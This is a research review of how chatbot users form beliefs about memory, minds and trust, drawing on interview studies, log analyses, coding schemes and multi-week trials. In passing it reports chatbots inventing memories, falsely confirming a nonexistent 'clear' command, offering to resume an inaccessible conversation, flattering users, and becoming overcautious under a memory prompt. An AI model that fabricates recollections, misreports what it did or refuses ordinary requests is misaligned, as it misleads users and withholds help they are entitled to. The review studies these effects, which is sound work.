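### Invented recollections

A chatbot can also output a memory that no stored text supports. In *Before Bringing It Up*, Guo, He and Quan (2026) interviewed a user whose companion chatbot output a made-up romantic past for a fictional character. The user had to correct it: "That episode does not exist."

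A chatbot can invent such memories even when its memory feature is working properly, because chatbots tend to go along with whatever past a user's message assumes. OpenAI suggests asking ChatGPT what it remembers as one way to review its memory, but the answer is also generated text, so it can be invented too. Users can delete a false note, but an invented memory has no entry to delete, and they may not recognise it as invented unless they remember the real events well.

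### What users believe

For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), Zhang, Ma and colleagues interviewed 18 people in China, most of them students or recent graduates, about ChatGPT's memory. The answers fell into four groups:

- Memory lasts only for the session. One participant said that it existed "in the same dialogue, but not across dialogues".
- Memory becomes part of the model's training. Two participants wondered whether the company trained the model further on users' conversations.
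- The software actively selects and summarises. One participant imagined it extracting the important points and putting them in a separate "memory".
- Some participants didn't know. One was unsure whether ChatGPT had a memory function at all.

Zhang and colleagues treat much of this as misunderstanding, but several of the answers describe part of a real system, which people seem to have mistaken for the whole. The belief that a chatbot remembers only within a session is correct for the current conversation, and entirely correct for a chatbot without a memory feature. The third answer is close to how saved notes and summaries work. The belief about training also has some basis, since OpenAI may use conversations from personal accounts to improve its models if a setting allows it, but ChatGPT doesn't rely on this training to recall a user's dog a week later.

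These beliefs affect what people do. Participants who thought that memory ended with the session opened a new chat to "reset" the model when it got stuck. One participant, who suspected that conversations were used for training, worried about where his data would end up. Someone with that worry might leave out facts the chatbot needs to answer well. The interviews can't show how common each belief is. Several participants also still listed GPT-3.5 among the models they used, so people may know more about memory features today.

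O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, looked for mistaken expectations in the logs of 11,429 conversations about Python programming. The conversations came from a free service with no accounts and no memory between sessions, so any user who expected it to recall an earlier session was wrong. A language model picked out likely cases, and the researchers then read 754 conversations. They found at least one of eight misconceptions in 450 of them.

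Only eight of the 450 conversations involved memory of an earlier session, compared with 221 in which the user expected the chatbot to read a web page. One user asked to be reminded of an instruction given "earlier". Another pasted a script that "you and i were working on" and grew frustrated when the replies showed no knowledge of that work. In five other conversations, users tried to wipe the session by typing a command such as "clear". The chatbot never told them that no such command existed. It replied "Understood!" to one of them, although the earlier messages were still in the conversation.

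Memory errors may still be common despite the small numbers, because O'Brien and colleagues could count only what users wrote, and a person who relies on a chatbot's memory often writes nothing about it. The man with the nut allergy, for example, simply asks for a cake. On the other hand, some of the eight may not have been mistaken, since "do you remember our last convo?" could be a sincere question. A chatbot's reply can also let a false belief persist. In one case, a user explained that a laptop had died during an earlier conversation about physics, and the chatbot, which had no access to that conversation, asked whether the user would like to continue it.

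### Three errors and their consequences

**Assuming that an allergy is remembered.** The man with the nut allergy gets a safe cake recipe only if the software saves his allergy and adds it to the input when he asks, and the model takes it into account. The first step can fail with Claude, because by default it doesn't store health information. A notice explaining this appears only once, the first time the software declines to save something sensitive. If he dismissed it months ago after a remark about politics, he gets no warning that his allergy wasn't saved. If he has a paid plan, a search of his old chats might still find the allergy.

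ChatGPT doesn't search the user's history for every reply, so it may miss the allergy if it was mentioned in an old chat. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* advises people to use saved memories for anything ChatGPT should always take into account. Saving the allergy makes the second step more dependable but doesn't guarantee the third, so it is safer to type "no nuts" again.

**Assuming that deleting a chat erases what was said in it.** Owen, a hypothetical user, tells a chatbot that he is applying for jobs in Canada and hasn't told his wife. He deletes the chat that evening, but the software has already saved the note "User is applying for jobs in Canada", which deleting the chat doesn't remove. A month later his wife uses the shared account to ask about a new kitchen, and the reply suggests waiting until after the move to Canada.

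Owen believed that deleting the conversation deleted everything made from it. OpenAI tells users who want to remove a fact from ChatGPT to delete both the saved note and the original chat, and to check the summary, their files and any connected apps. Choosing "Don't mention this again" only makes the fact less likely to come up. Google says Gemini users must delete every chat containing the information and disconnect the app it came from, because either source can supply it again.

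**Mistaking a stored note for personal regard.** Nadia, also hypothetical, tells a chatbot about an upcoming audition. On the day, the chatbot wishes her luck in its first reply, while her flatmate forgets. Nadia decides that the chatbot cares about her more than her flatmate does, and from then on she tells only the chatbot when she feels unable to cope.

Nadia's inference would be reasonable if a person had remembered her audition. Aschenbrenner and colleagues cite research in which people took being remembered or forgotten as a sign of how much they mattered to someone. People can't remember everything, so what they do remember is some evidence of what they care about. Software stores notes about everyone who uses it, mostly without their asking, and the greeting shows only that a line about the audition was in the model's input. Nadia is right that the chatbot has a record of her audition,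 but wrong to use that record to decide who would help her in a crisis.

### Does recall make a machine seem more human?

Aschenbrenner and colleagues tested how a robot's recall of personal details affects people's impressions of it. In an online survey, participants gave their name and five preferences, including a comfort food, a hobby and a dream destination. A week later, 43 of them, mostly students, watched two videos in random order of Kim, the robot head, responding to the same six prompts. In one video, Kim gave generic answers, such as suggesting that the participant order pizza. In the other, Kim drew on the participant's survey answers, for example by suggesting ramen and adding that the participant had mentioned it as a favourite comfort meal.

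Participants rated Kim on 16 adjectives, from 1 to 7. The researchers averaged these into four scales.

| Scale or adjective | Without memory | With memory | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sociability (warm, likeable, trustworthy, friendly) | 3.77 | 4.40 | Yes |
| "Warm" alone | 3.07 | 3.91 | Yes |
| "Trustworthy" alone | 3.21 | 4.09 | Yes |
| Agency (self-reliant, rational, intentional, intelligent) | 4.25 | 4.36 | No |
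| Animacy (alive, natural, real, humanlike) | 2.78 | 3.02 | No |
| Disturbance (creepy, scary, uncanny, weird) | 4.22 | 4.23 | No |

Recall made Kim seem kinder and more trustworthy without clearly making it seem more alive or more intentional. If the same holds for chatbots, a memory feature could make users trust a chatbot more without making them see more of a mind in it, and asking them whether it seems human would miss the effect. But "trustworthy" is a broad word, and nobody had to act on Kim's advice, so the experiment can't show overtrust.

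The study also can't show that recall has no effect on agency or animacy. With 43 people, a small effect could easily go unnoticed, and the animacy rating did rise slightly. Participants only watched videos, and a user in conversation might react more strongly. The preferences were harmless, which may be why Kim seemed no creepier when it mentioned them. Ramen is also a better suggestion than pizza for someone who loves ramen, so participants may have liked the more suitable answers as much as Kim's apparent memory. A third video, with equally suitable answers but no mention of the past, would help to separate these two effects.

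Some people say that recall makes a character seem real. One user told Guo and colleagues in an interview that when a companion remembered something unprompted, "It feels like he is a real person." She used the chatbot for role-play, so she may have been describing how absorbing the story was rather than what she believed about the software.

### When recall is welcome

Guo and colleagues interviewed 14 users of virtual characters and AI companions, eight of them specifically about memory. Users liked it when a companion continued something from earlier conversations. One was pleased when her companion asked whether her latest batch of jasmine had dried yet. Another enjoyed a role-play in which the character again put her hand in his pocket, without mentioning that he had done it before.

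Even when chatbots remembered accurately, they sometimes used the memory in the wrong situation. One asked a user "are you okay?" while she was happily singing karaoke, because she had felt low two days earlier. When another user wanted an iced drink on a hot day, the chatbot kept advising against cold drinks because of an earlier preference. Some companions returned to painful subjects that users had tried to leave, or brought personal details into an unrelated task. Users also disliked fixed labels. One said the chatbot still treated her as guarded even when she spoke openly.

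From these interviews, Guo and colleagues developed Reconsider, a set of instructions that a model receives along with the stored information. It prescribes five checks for each item:

1. Is the information about the right person, and is it still true?
2. Has the user permitted this use of it?
3. Would the reply be worse without it?
4. Is there a reason to use it now?
5. Does it support the conclusion the reply would draw from it?

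Depending on the answers, the model should ignore the item, let it shape the reply silently, mention it openly or ask the user first.

Guo and colleagues compared replies written with Reconsider and replies written with a few brief rules, using 80 invented situations and five models. Two other language models judged the replies. The first rated Reconsider better in 36.5% of the 400 pairs and the brief rules better in 21.3%, a lead of about 15 percentage points. With the second, the lead was about 23 points. Much of this lead may have come from Reconsider's general advice about conversation. When the researchers kept that advice and removed only the parts about memory, the full version led the shortened one by 6 and 8 points on the two models they tested. No users rated the replies, so it is unclear whether people would prefer those written with Reconsider.

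The instructions could also make a model too cautious. One user, who was worried about a delayed project and a lease renewal, wrote that "that thing" was keeping her awake. With Reconsider, one model replied that it couldn't tell what she meant and asked her to name it. With the brief rules, the same model suggested that she might mean either the project or the lease, and both judges preferred this reply.

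When a chatbot uses a stored fact without saying so, people also have less chance to find out what the software has kept. If the chatbot had mentioned the jobs in Canada the next time Owen opened it, he could have deleted the note before his wife asked about the kitchen. Silent use may still feel more natural than a reply that begins "I remember", and the role-play user clearly enjoyed it.

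## Which signs in users' messages reveal these beliefs?

A sign is a feature of a user's messages or conduct that suggests a belief. Nothing Owen typed would have shown that he thought deleting a chat erased everything in it. Nadia's belief would be easier to spot, because a person who thinks a chatbot cares about her may thank it, confide in it or ask how it feels. But people can write most such things without holding the belief. Researchers have begun to define such signs and label them in large collections of conversations.

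### Who attributes a mind to whom

Yan and colleagues developed a scheme that labels every message in a conversation by who attributes a mental state to whom. The scheme has four directions of attribution, shown here with examples the researchers wrote for their rules.

| Direction | What the writer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User to self | The user mentions their own mental state | "I'm feeling optimistic!" |
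| Assistant to self | The chatbot's reply presents it as having a mind | "I think that's smart" |
| User to assistant | The user treats the chatbot as having a mind | "What do you think?" |
| Assistant to user | The reply describes the user's state of mind | "It sounds like you have a great plan already" |

The third direction matters most here. Under its rules, "Thank you" alone doesn't count, because it expresses only the user's own gratitude. "Do you understand what I mean?" counts because it credits the chatbot with understanding, but "Do you know a good tutorial for loops?" is only a request for information. Calling the chatbot "someone who really gets it" counts, but calling it "my new personal coding guide" doesn't. A disclosure also counts if the user presents it as something told to a listener, as in "I haven't told anyone this".

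Counting words about mental states would work less well. When Yan and colleagues tried it, the counts were barely better than chance at distinguishing messages that attributed a mind to the assistant from other messages, because users mostly attributed a mind to it by asking for its view.

### From two coders to a classifier

The researchers applied the scheme in three steps:

1. Two trained coders labelled eight simulated conversations. The researchers used the first five to write the rules and adjust the instructions for a judge model. The coders labelled the last three after the rules for user-to-assistant attribution were fixed.
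2. The judge, GPT-6.1 Terra, labelled 1,560 conversations. For each label, it received only the message in question and the one before it.
3. The researchers trained a much smaller model, called a classifier, to reproduce the judge's labels, and used it on the full set of conversations. They estimate that the judge would have cost about $840 for the messages in the main analysis, which the classifier could label in about 25 minutes.

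The two coders' Krippendorff's alpha for user-to-assistant attribution was 0.90. It fell to 0.80 when the judge was added as a third rater, and to 0.78 when the classifier was added instead.

These are good scores, but they come from only 30 messages in three conversations, and only six or seven of those attributed a mind to the assistant. The classifier found four of the six on which both coders agreed. With so few cases, its true success rate could plausibly be from about 30% to 90%. It agreed well with the judge on a much larger sample, but that shows only that it learned to reproduce the judge's labels.

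Real messages may also be harder to label than simulated ones. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, researchers labelled messages from people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Three raters' agreement on whether a user implied that the chatbot was sentient was only 0.34 on a similar scale (Fleiss' kappa). The comparison is rough because this figure comes from just 20 messages and the labelling rules were different. Still, the raters often disagreed even though they were researchers on the project who knew the rules well.

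### What the simulated users wrote

Yan and colleagues told their simulated users to act as ordinary people and gave some of them one of 13 characteristics. The description of attachment anxiety, for example, included a fear of being abandoned and a need for reassurance. The researchers generated 23,400 conversations of up to ten user messages, each followed by a reply.

About 34% of the simulated users' messages attributed a mind to the assistant. Attachment anxiety raised the share by 13.4 percentage points, more than any other characteristic. Extraversion raised it by 12.1 points and an unmet need for connection by 10.2. The results for attachment anxiety and the need for connection fit the theory that people who want company more readily see minds in the things around them.

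The assistant's style made no significant difference to what users wrote. Instructions to flatter and accommodate the user changed the share by 1.0 point, and instructions to encourage independence left it unchanged. The flattering instructions raised by 15.2 points the share of the assistant's messages in which it attributed a mind to itself.

Memory raised users' mind attribution by 3.2 points, partly because some simulated users asked how the assistant knew something they hadn't told it. Yan and colleagues count this question as mind attribution because it treats the assistant as something that knows. Without these questions, the effect falls to 1.8 points. The question also suggests that the user had expected the assistant to remember less than it did.

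Attribution usually peaked at the second exchange, when users reacted to the assistant's first reply. The researchers read 40 of the longer conversations that had attribution at that exchange. It faded in 32 of them, most often because the user turned to the task.

All these figures are averages over four models that played the users, and the models behaved very differently.

| Model playing the user | Messages attributing a mind to the assistant | Effect of attachment anxiety | Effect of memory | Typical message length |
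|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSim-8B | 52.9% | +18.2 points | 0.0 | 186 words |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 33.2% | +24.0 points | +1.0 | 101 words |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.3% | +1.6 points | +9.2 | 69 words |
| GPT-6-luna | 17.8% | +8.7 points | +3.8 | 54 words |

(The lengths are medians for the ordinary user.)

No characteristic had a significant effect with all four models. With GPT-6-luna, even the early peak was missing, and attribution declined from the first exchange. The 34% can't be used as an estimate for real people, because choosing different models could have halved it or raised it by half.

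The models may also have been acting out their descriptions. The extravert was described as talkative and direct in stating views, and longer messages have more room for every kind of remark. When the researchers compared messages of similar length, the effect of extraversion fell by about half. Describing the user as inexperienced with AI raised attribution by 4.9 points, but describing the user as experienced also raised it by 3.6 points, which suggests that inexperience itself did not make the difference.

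It is especially doubtful that the lack of an effect of style would hold for real people. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, changing a chatbot's wording changed how humanlike real users found it. Yan and colleagues cite a study in which an AI's characteristics had a much larger effect on people than on simulated users, and they warn against taking their own result as evidence that a flattering assistant is safe. They offer their findings as hypotheses to test on people, with attachment anxiety and the unmet need for connection as the strongest candidates.

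### Candidate signs

The table below lists signs of the mistaken beliefs classified earlier. "Checked" means researchers have defined the sign, or a broader category that includes it, and compared how different raters label it. "Untested" means the sign follows from the classification, but none of the published schemes discussed here lists it separately. Most of the examples are invented.

| Belief | Sign and example | Innocent reading | Status |
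|---|---|---|---|
| It feels | Asking about its feelings: "Are you disappointed in me?" | A joke or a role-play | Checked |
| It understands me | Crediting it with understanding: "You understand why this hurts me" | Praise for an apt reply | Checked |
| It understands me | Confiding in it as a listener: "I haven't told anyone this" | Writing as if in a diary | Thinly checked |
| It cares or wants something | Asking what it wants: "What do you want to ask me?" | Practising for an interview | Checked, but only as mind attribution |
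| It promised | Counting on a later action: "You'll remind me on Friday, right?" | The product does have reminders | Untested |
| It is plotting against me | Suspecting a motive: "Why are you keeping this from me?" | A fair question about the company's rules | Untested |
| It remembers more than it does | Referring to a past chat without supplying it: "Carry on with Tuesday's plan" | The product does have a memory feature | Checked |
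| It remembers less than it does | Treating deletion as erasure: "I'll delete this later, so I can be frank" | The user plans to delete the saved notes too | Untested |
| It remembers in a way that it doesn't | Asking for a full record: "List every migraine I've had since March" | The user will compare it with a diary | Untested |
| It is more accurate than it is | Dismissing other sources: "You're the only source I trust now" | Exaggeration | Tested on invented dialogues only |
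| It is good at everything | Carrying trust over: "You were right about my tax, so which pension?" | A friendly way to change the subject | Untested |
| It has the right to decide for me | Ranking its judgement above one's own: "You know better than me" | It does know more about that subject | Checked |
| It has the right to decide for me | Handing over a decision: "Just tell me what to do" | Wanting a quick suggestion | Checked |

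Raters can agree on whether a message contains one of the checked signs, but even the studies that checked them did not establish what the users who wrote such messages believed.

The checks also vary in quality. Yan and colleagues' rules include one for confiding in a listener. The judge applied it to "I've never talked about this with anyone", but neither coder had. O'Brien and colleagues checked references to a past chat together with seven other mistaken expectations, and their three raters' agreement of 0.72 is for all eight combined. O'Brien and colleagues count a reference to a past chat only if the user doesn't supply the missing text. Someone who writes "you said this yesterday" and pastes in the old reply evidently doesn't expect the chatbot to have it.

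*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes signs that a user is letting the chatbot decide. The study used a language model to rate real conversations with Claude on four levels, from none to severe. A user who treats the chatbot as an authority might write "you're the expert on this" at the mild level and "I submit to your wisdom completely" at the severe one. A single request for direction rates lower than a habit of asking "what should I do". More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a person's. This is a generous standard, because a rater who always answered "mild" would miss it only on the severe cases.

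*Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) describes a detector for one-sided attachment. A sentence about the media lying, followed by "You're the only source I trust now," was enough for the detector to flag one conversation. However, Claude wrote all 30 test dialogues, and a message written to illustrate attachment is likely to be clearer than a real one.

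### An invented example

Ruth, a hypothetical user, is deciding whether to take a job in Leeds or move home to look after her mother. Her chatbot has no memory feature, and she has just opened a new session. The table lists eight of her messages in order, with their codes. The codes in the middle column follow Yan and colleagues' rules.

| Ruth's message | Attributes a mind to the chatbot? | What else it may show |
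|---|---|---|
| "Did you think any more about what I told you on Sunday?" | Yes, thinking | She expects it to remember Sunday's chat |
| "OK, here it is again: the Leeds job, and Mum being ill." | No | She has supplied the facts, so there is no memory sign |
| "Thanks, that's really helpful." | No, only her own gratitude | Nothing |
| "What do you think?" | Yes, judging | Perhaps only a request for advice |
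| "I haven't told anyone this, but I don't want to move home." | Yes, by treating it as a listener | She may feel safer telling it than telling a friend |
| "Do you know what carers get paid?" | No, a request for information | Nothing |
| "Are you disappointed in me?" | Yes, feeling | She may be weighing its approval |
| "You know better than me. Pick one and I'll sign tonight." | Yes, knowing | She is handing over the decision |

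Researchers can also code the chatbot's replies. "I'm glad you told me" attributes gladness to the chatbot, and "It sounds like you feel guilty" attributes guilt to Ruth. "That's a wise plan" doesn't count as attributing a mind to the chatbot, because nothing in it marks the opinion as the chatbot's own.

Five of Ruth's eight messages attribute a mind to the chatbot under these rules. The rules in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* would probably count only two, the ones about thinking since Sunday and being disappointed. They exclude wording that mentions a mental state only as a figure of speech or in a technical sense, such as "Do you understand what I am saying?", whereas Yan and colleagues count an almost identical question. A figure for how often users attribute minds to chatbots is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rules were used to count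 them.

The number of signs is also a poor measure of risk. Ruth's last message matters most because she is about to sign something. If she had sent only that message, she would have shown far fewer signs but faced about the same risk.

### Innocent readings

Yan and colleagues exclude thanks, greetings and most praise, which removes many false positives, but one of their worked examples still counts politeness as evidence. In it, a user thanks the assistant warmly and then asks, "Do you know any good forums or Discord servers" for meeting other developers. They count the question as an implicit attribution of a mind only because it comes with thanks. The user may just be polite, and people who are polite to everyone could score higher than brusque people with the same beliefs.

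**Figures of speech.** Under the same scheme, raters label the language whether or not the writer means it literally. They also label denials, so on a strict reading "I know you don't feel anything" could count as attributing a mind to the chatbot, despite expressing the opposite belief. This is reasonable for studying how people talk, but not for finding people who are mistaken. Checking whether the user builds on the phrase helps identify those people. For example, "You seem confused" followed by a clearer question is probably shorthand, but "You seem confused, so I'll let you rest" is harder to read as shorthand.

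**Role-play.** A user who has asked for a story about a lonely robot may write "Do you miss me?" as a line in the story. The judge model receives only one earlier message, so it can't account for a game the user set up ten messages before. The researchers who studied real chat logs gave their model three earlier messages and told it to ignore playful or hypothetical talk of personhood, but they still needed many rounds of revision to separate role-play from sincere statements. Their label for romantic interest deliberately includes role-play, so the label alone doesn't show that a user believes the chatbot loves them.

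**"What do you think?"** is the most important case, because requests for the assistant's view appeared in at least 39.5% of the simulated messages that attributed a mind to it. In 24%, a phrase search found no other kind of attribution. The question is very weak evidence of what any one user believes, since it is the normal English way to request an assessment, which a chatbot can usefully give whether or not it has opinions. "What do you really think, not what they trained you to say?" is better evidence, because it implies that the chatbot has a private opinion behind its answer. When Yan and colleagues ignored all messages containing requests for the assistant's view, the effects of attachment anxiety and extraversion fell by about half but remained significant, so these requests don't account for the whole pattern.

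O'Brien and colleagues point out that people sometimes make impossible requests to test what a chatbot can do, and that some of the prompts in their data looked like homework pasted in whole. They therefore describe their labels as showing what a prompt assumes, and only indirectly what the user believes.

As with pretence, the user's response to a challenge helps show what they believe. One programmer asked the chatbot to decode some text. When it said it couldn't, the programmer replied, "You are able to give the output just give it". Insisting after a correction is stronger evidence of a belief than the original request, though the user may still have only hoped that pushing would work.

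### Why silence proves little

If most users who hold a belief never show a particular sign of it, the absence of that sign is only weak evidence that a user doesn't hold the belief. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 users believe a chatbot cares about them. Sixty of them write something that suggests this belief, and so do 40 of the other 800, who are joking or being polite. Then 60 of the 100 users who show the sign hold the belief, but so do 140 of the 900 who don't show it. That is about 16%, not much lower than the 20% among all users.

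Some users write too little to reveal these beliefs. A user who thinks the chatbot likes her may type only "cake recipe, serves 8", while a more talkative user with the same belief might reveal it several times in one message.

Overtrust can be just as hard to see. O'Brien and colleagues describe a user who asked for the temperature of the Earth in what looked like a homework problem. The chatbot answered about 0.6 kelvin (roughly −272 °C) instead of about 255 kelvin, and the user went on to the next problem without comment. The user may have believed the answer, or noticed the mistake and corrected it on paper. Users can check an answer elsewhere without leaving any trace in the chat. Sharma and colleagues also note that someone who follows a chatbot's advice and regrets it may never return to say so.

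A user who wrongly believes the chatbot remembers a fact may not repeat it, so the mistake can leave no sign in his message. The cake request from the man with the nut allergy looks the same as one from a man with no allergy. To find the mistake, a researcher would have to compare the request with what he typed last month, or ask him what he expects the chatbot to remember.

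## How do these beliefs change over repeated conversations?

A user's belief that a chatbot cares about her could grow a little with each conversation, or fade as the chatbot stops being new. It could peak early, as mind attribution did among the simulated users. It could also stay level for weeks and then change suddenly, perhaps when the chatbot gets her cat's name wrong.

How these beliefs change over time matters for judging risk, because most experiments on anthropomorphism and trust last a single session. Those experiments understate the danger to someone who has used a chatbot every day for a year if the beliefs grow steadily, and overstate it if the beliefs fade.

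A few trials have followed the same people for longer. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) studied 992 people over five days, and *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (Sumida, Saeki and colleagues, 2026) studied 24 students over ten daily sessions. Two trials lasted four weeks. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) recruited 2,028 British adults, and *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) recruited 981 people.

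| Trial | Conversations | What differed between groups | Relevant questions, and when people answered them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | 15 to 20 minutes a day for five days | Memory of earlier sessions, survey information or neither | Closeness, competence and willingness to act on advice, after every session |
| Sumida and colleagues | About five minutes of speech in each of ten sessions | Nothing: everyone had the same agent with memory | Perceived memory and familiarity, after every session |
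| Kirk and colleagues | 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks | Friendliness, topic and memory | Feeling understood and seeing a friend or a tool, weekly; consciousness, at the end |
| Fang and colleagues | Four weeks, with more than 300,000 messages in all | Voice and topic | Trust, at the end |

The trial by Fang and colleagues can't show whether trust grew. Each person rated their trust only once, so a high rating could mean that trust had risen over the month or that it had started even higher and fallen. Everyone in the trial also used a chatbot, so there was no comparison group without one.

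### Steady growth

The best evidence for steady growth comes from Akbulut and colleagues. Their participants asked a chatbot for relationship advice on topics such as personal boundaries and planning a difficult conversation. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. In the memory group, the chatbot's input included a summary of the person's earlier sessions. In the survey group, it included a description of the person drawn from a long questionnaire about personality, work, politics, hobbies and recent life events, which everyone had filled in beforehand. In the control group, the chatbot started afresh every day.

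The researchers measured closeness by asking participants to choose one of seven pictures of two circles, "Self" and "Other", which overlap more in each successive picture. Closeness rose by about 0.15 steps on this scale per session, or 0.6 between the first day and the fifth. Participants also rated their agreement that they would act on that day's advice. In the control group, agreement rose by 0.08 points per session on a seven-point scale, about 0.3 points in all. People in all three groups found the chatbot more competent and useful as the days went by.

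These changes are modest, and an average slope doesn't show that they were steady. Suppose a group's closeness over five daily sessions is 4.0, 4.1, 4.2, 4.3 and 4.4. The best-fitting line rises by 0.1 per session. It rises by the same amount if closeness jumps from 4.0 to 4.5 on the second day and then stays there. Another week would probably raise closeness further in the first group but might not in the second.

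Akbulut and colleagues attribute the rise to repeated exposure to the chatbot, but everyone in their trial talked to one, so the results don't show how participants would have changed without it. Participants also spent well over an hour that week thinking about people they loved or had fallen out with, and they got used to the routine of answering the same questions five times. If they took the topics in the order listed, they moved from the ingredients of a healthy relationship on the first day to an old hurt on the fourth, which could make the conversations feel deeper regardless of the chatbot. Of the 1,107 people who completed the first session, 999 completed all five, and those who were warming to the chatbot may have been more likely to stay.

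A group that used no AI would help to separate these causes. Its members could write about the same topics in a diary and then say how comfortable they would be asking a chatbot for advice, but they couldn't rate their closeness to a chatbot they had never used. A better comparison group for closeness would talk to the chatbot on the first and last days and keep a diary in between. If closeness rose by 0.4 in this group and by 0.6 among daily users, only 0.2 of the daily users' increase would come from talking to the chatbot on the other three days.

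The missing group also makes the trial's most worrying result hard to interpret. After five days, the control and memory groups reported being less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. The chatbot may have made human advisers seem less attractive, or several days of discussing draining friendships and broken trust may have put people off their friends. The survey group discussed the same topics but didn't show this drop for friends and experts, which is evidence against the second explanation. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot drawing on a bank of survey answers felt more like a machine and so less like a substitute for a person. This is still a guess, because they didn't ask participants how humanlike it seemed.

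They connect the drop with a 2026 paper by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time*. The paper's three-week trial found the effect stated in its title. This is a serious possible harm, but it doesn't show whether users saw more of a mind in the chatbot, because people can find their friends hard work compared with a chatbot they regard as software.

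Willingness to confide grew more consistently across the trials than any belief about the chatbot. Participants in the five-day trial rated their conversations as deeper each session. In the student trial, comfort talking about personal matters was the only one of five measures that clearly rose, by about 0.7 points out of seven over the ten sessions. Kirk and colleagues had some people discuss their personal lives and others debate government policy. In the first week, the personal group was 4 points out of 100 more comfortable sharing private thoughts than the policy group, and by the fourth week the difference was 9 points. These increases don't require a growing belief that the chatbot has a mind, since a user may confide more simply because nothing bad happened the last time.

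### Testing for overreliance with a paperclip

A rise in perceived competence isn't overtrust unless the chatbot is less competent than people think. Relationship advice rarely has a right answer, so on the last day Akbulut and colleagues instead asked participants to list up to 20 uses for a paperclip. They promised ten cents for each physically possible use, plus two dollars if the whole list was possible. (Everyone eventually got the full bonus.) Anyone who got stuck could open a box of 20 suggestions from an AI assistant. Half were sensible, such as scratching lottery tickets or resetting a router. The researchers had chosen the other half to be impossible, such as slicing loaves of bread or extending a wifi signal. They counted how many impossible suggestions each person included.

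On average, the memory group included 0.12 more of these suggestions than the control group, and the survey group included 0.17 more. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the task gives no sign that personalisation made people more gullible. A small effect is still possible, since the margin of error for the memory group extends to about half a suggestion.

The memory group also accepted, on average, about half a suggestion more from the ten plausible ones. This came from an exploratory analysis, which the researchers didn't correct for multiple tests as they did their planned ones. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in about one such test in 37, and they ran dozens. If the difference is real, it would mean that people who had used a chatbot with memory were slightly more willing to take its help, which isn't overreliance when the suggestions are good.

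The scoring is also debatable. One of the "impossible" uses is replacing a compass needle, which a magnetised steel paperclip can do, so a participant who accepted it may have known this. People did the task only once, so it can't measure whether they became less careful during the week.

The task tests whether trust carries over from one subject to another, as Helen's did from her tax return to her pension. A chatbot's memory of someone's quarrels might well influence how she handles the next quarrel without affecting what she believes about paperclips. The finding is reassuring about general gullibility, but it is little evidence of how people treat advice on the subject the chatbot remembers.

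### Early impressions and fading novelty

Kirk and colleagues made five versions of one chatbot that differed in how much they behaved like a friend. The friendliest told jokes, expressed emotions, claimed experiences of its own and showed an interest in the user, while the coldest was formal and impersonal. They made the versions by adding or subtracting a set of numbers, called a steering vector, in the model's internal calculations. This let them change the friendliness in even steps, and the effect lasted even when a user asked the chatbot to behave differently.

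After the first session, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was only 4 points. Part of the friendly versions' appeal was novelty, as their ratings fell by 0.17 points per session, but ratings of the cold versions also rose by 0.19 points per session. Ratings of how helpful the chatbot was did not change in this way.

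Liking a chatbot is different from believing that it understands you. Each Friday, the trial measured something closer to that belief by asking participants how connected they felt to the chatbot, and how far they thought it was aware of their thoughts or feelings and really understood them. The average score fell by 1.7 points a week, or about 5 points between the first Friday and the last. It fell faster with the friendlier versions, although these still scored higher overall. Marta, who thinks the chatbot understands her marriage, might therefore become less sure of this on her own, but at this rate it would take a long time.

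Participants also rated whether the chatbot was more like a tool or a friend. On average, they placed it nearer to a tool. The friendly versions scored 14 points closer to "friend" than the cold ones, and the ratings did not change significantly from week to week. Kirk and colleagues conclude that people formed this view in the first week and then kept it. That fits an early rise followed by a plateau better than steady growth. The ratings can't confirm or exclude an early peak, because they were first collected on the first Friday and would have missed a peak earlier that week.

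People might grow closer to a chatbot during the first week and then slowly grow less close over the next three, which would reconcile the weekly decline in feeling understood with the daily rise in closeness that Akbulut and colleagues found. Their trial ended on the fifth day, about when Kirk and colleagues took their first measurement. This explanation is a conjecture, since the two studies used different questions, topics and chatbots. To test it, researchers would have to ask people the same question about closeness or understanding every day for a month.

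Attachment persisted as the novelty faded. People's sadness that the week's conversations were over rose by about 1.9 points a week, mostly because of a jump in the last week, when they were about to lose the chatbot. It is therefore doubtful that attachment had been building all month. They might have felt much less sad on the first Friday simply because they would talk to the chatbot again on Monday.

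Individual participants also changed in ways that the averages don't show. Kirk and colleagues sorted participants by whether their liking for the chatbot and their sadness at parting rose or fell over the month. Both rose for 45% of people and both fell for 18%. For 23%, liking fell while sadness rose, which the researchers regard as a possible sign of dependence. They used only the direction of each trend, so someone whose liking fell slightly counts the same as someone who came to dislike the chatbot. In Guingrich and Graziano's three-week trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, people's existing desire to connect also helped to predict anthropomorphism.

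### Does it take repetition to believe in a conscious chatbot?

Kirk and colleagues asked about consciousness only after the four weeks, so they can't show how the belief developed, but they can compare groups because they assigned the versions at random. People who had used the friendly versions said AI assistants seemed more conscious, by 11 points out of 100. They were also more inclined to believe that assistants really are conscious and have feelings, by 5 points, though most participants still thought they are not. The questions were about AI assistants in general, so using one friendly chatbot for a month affected people's views of other assistants too.

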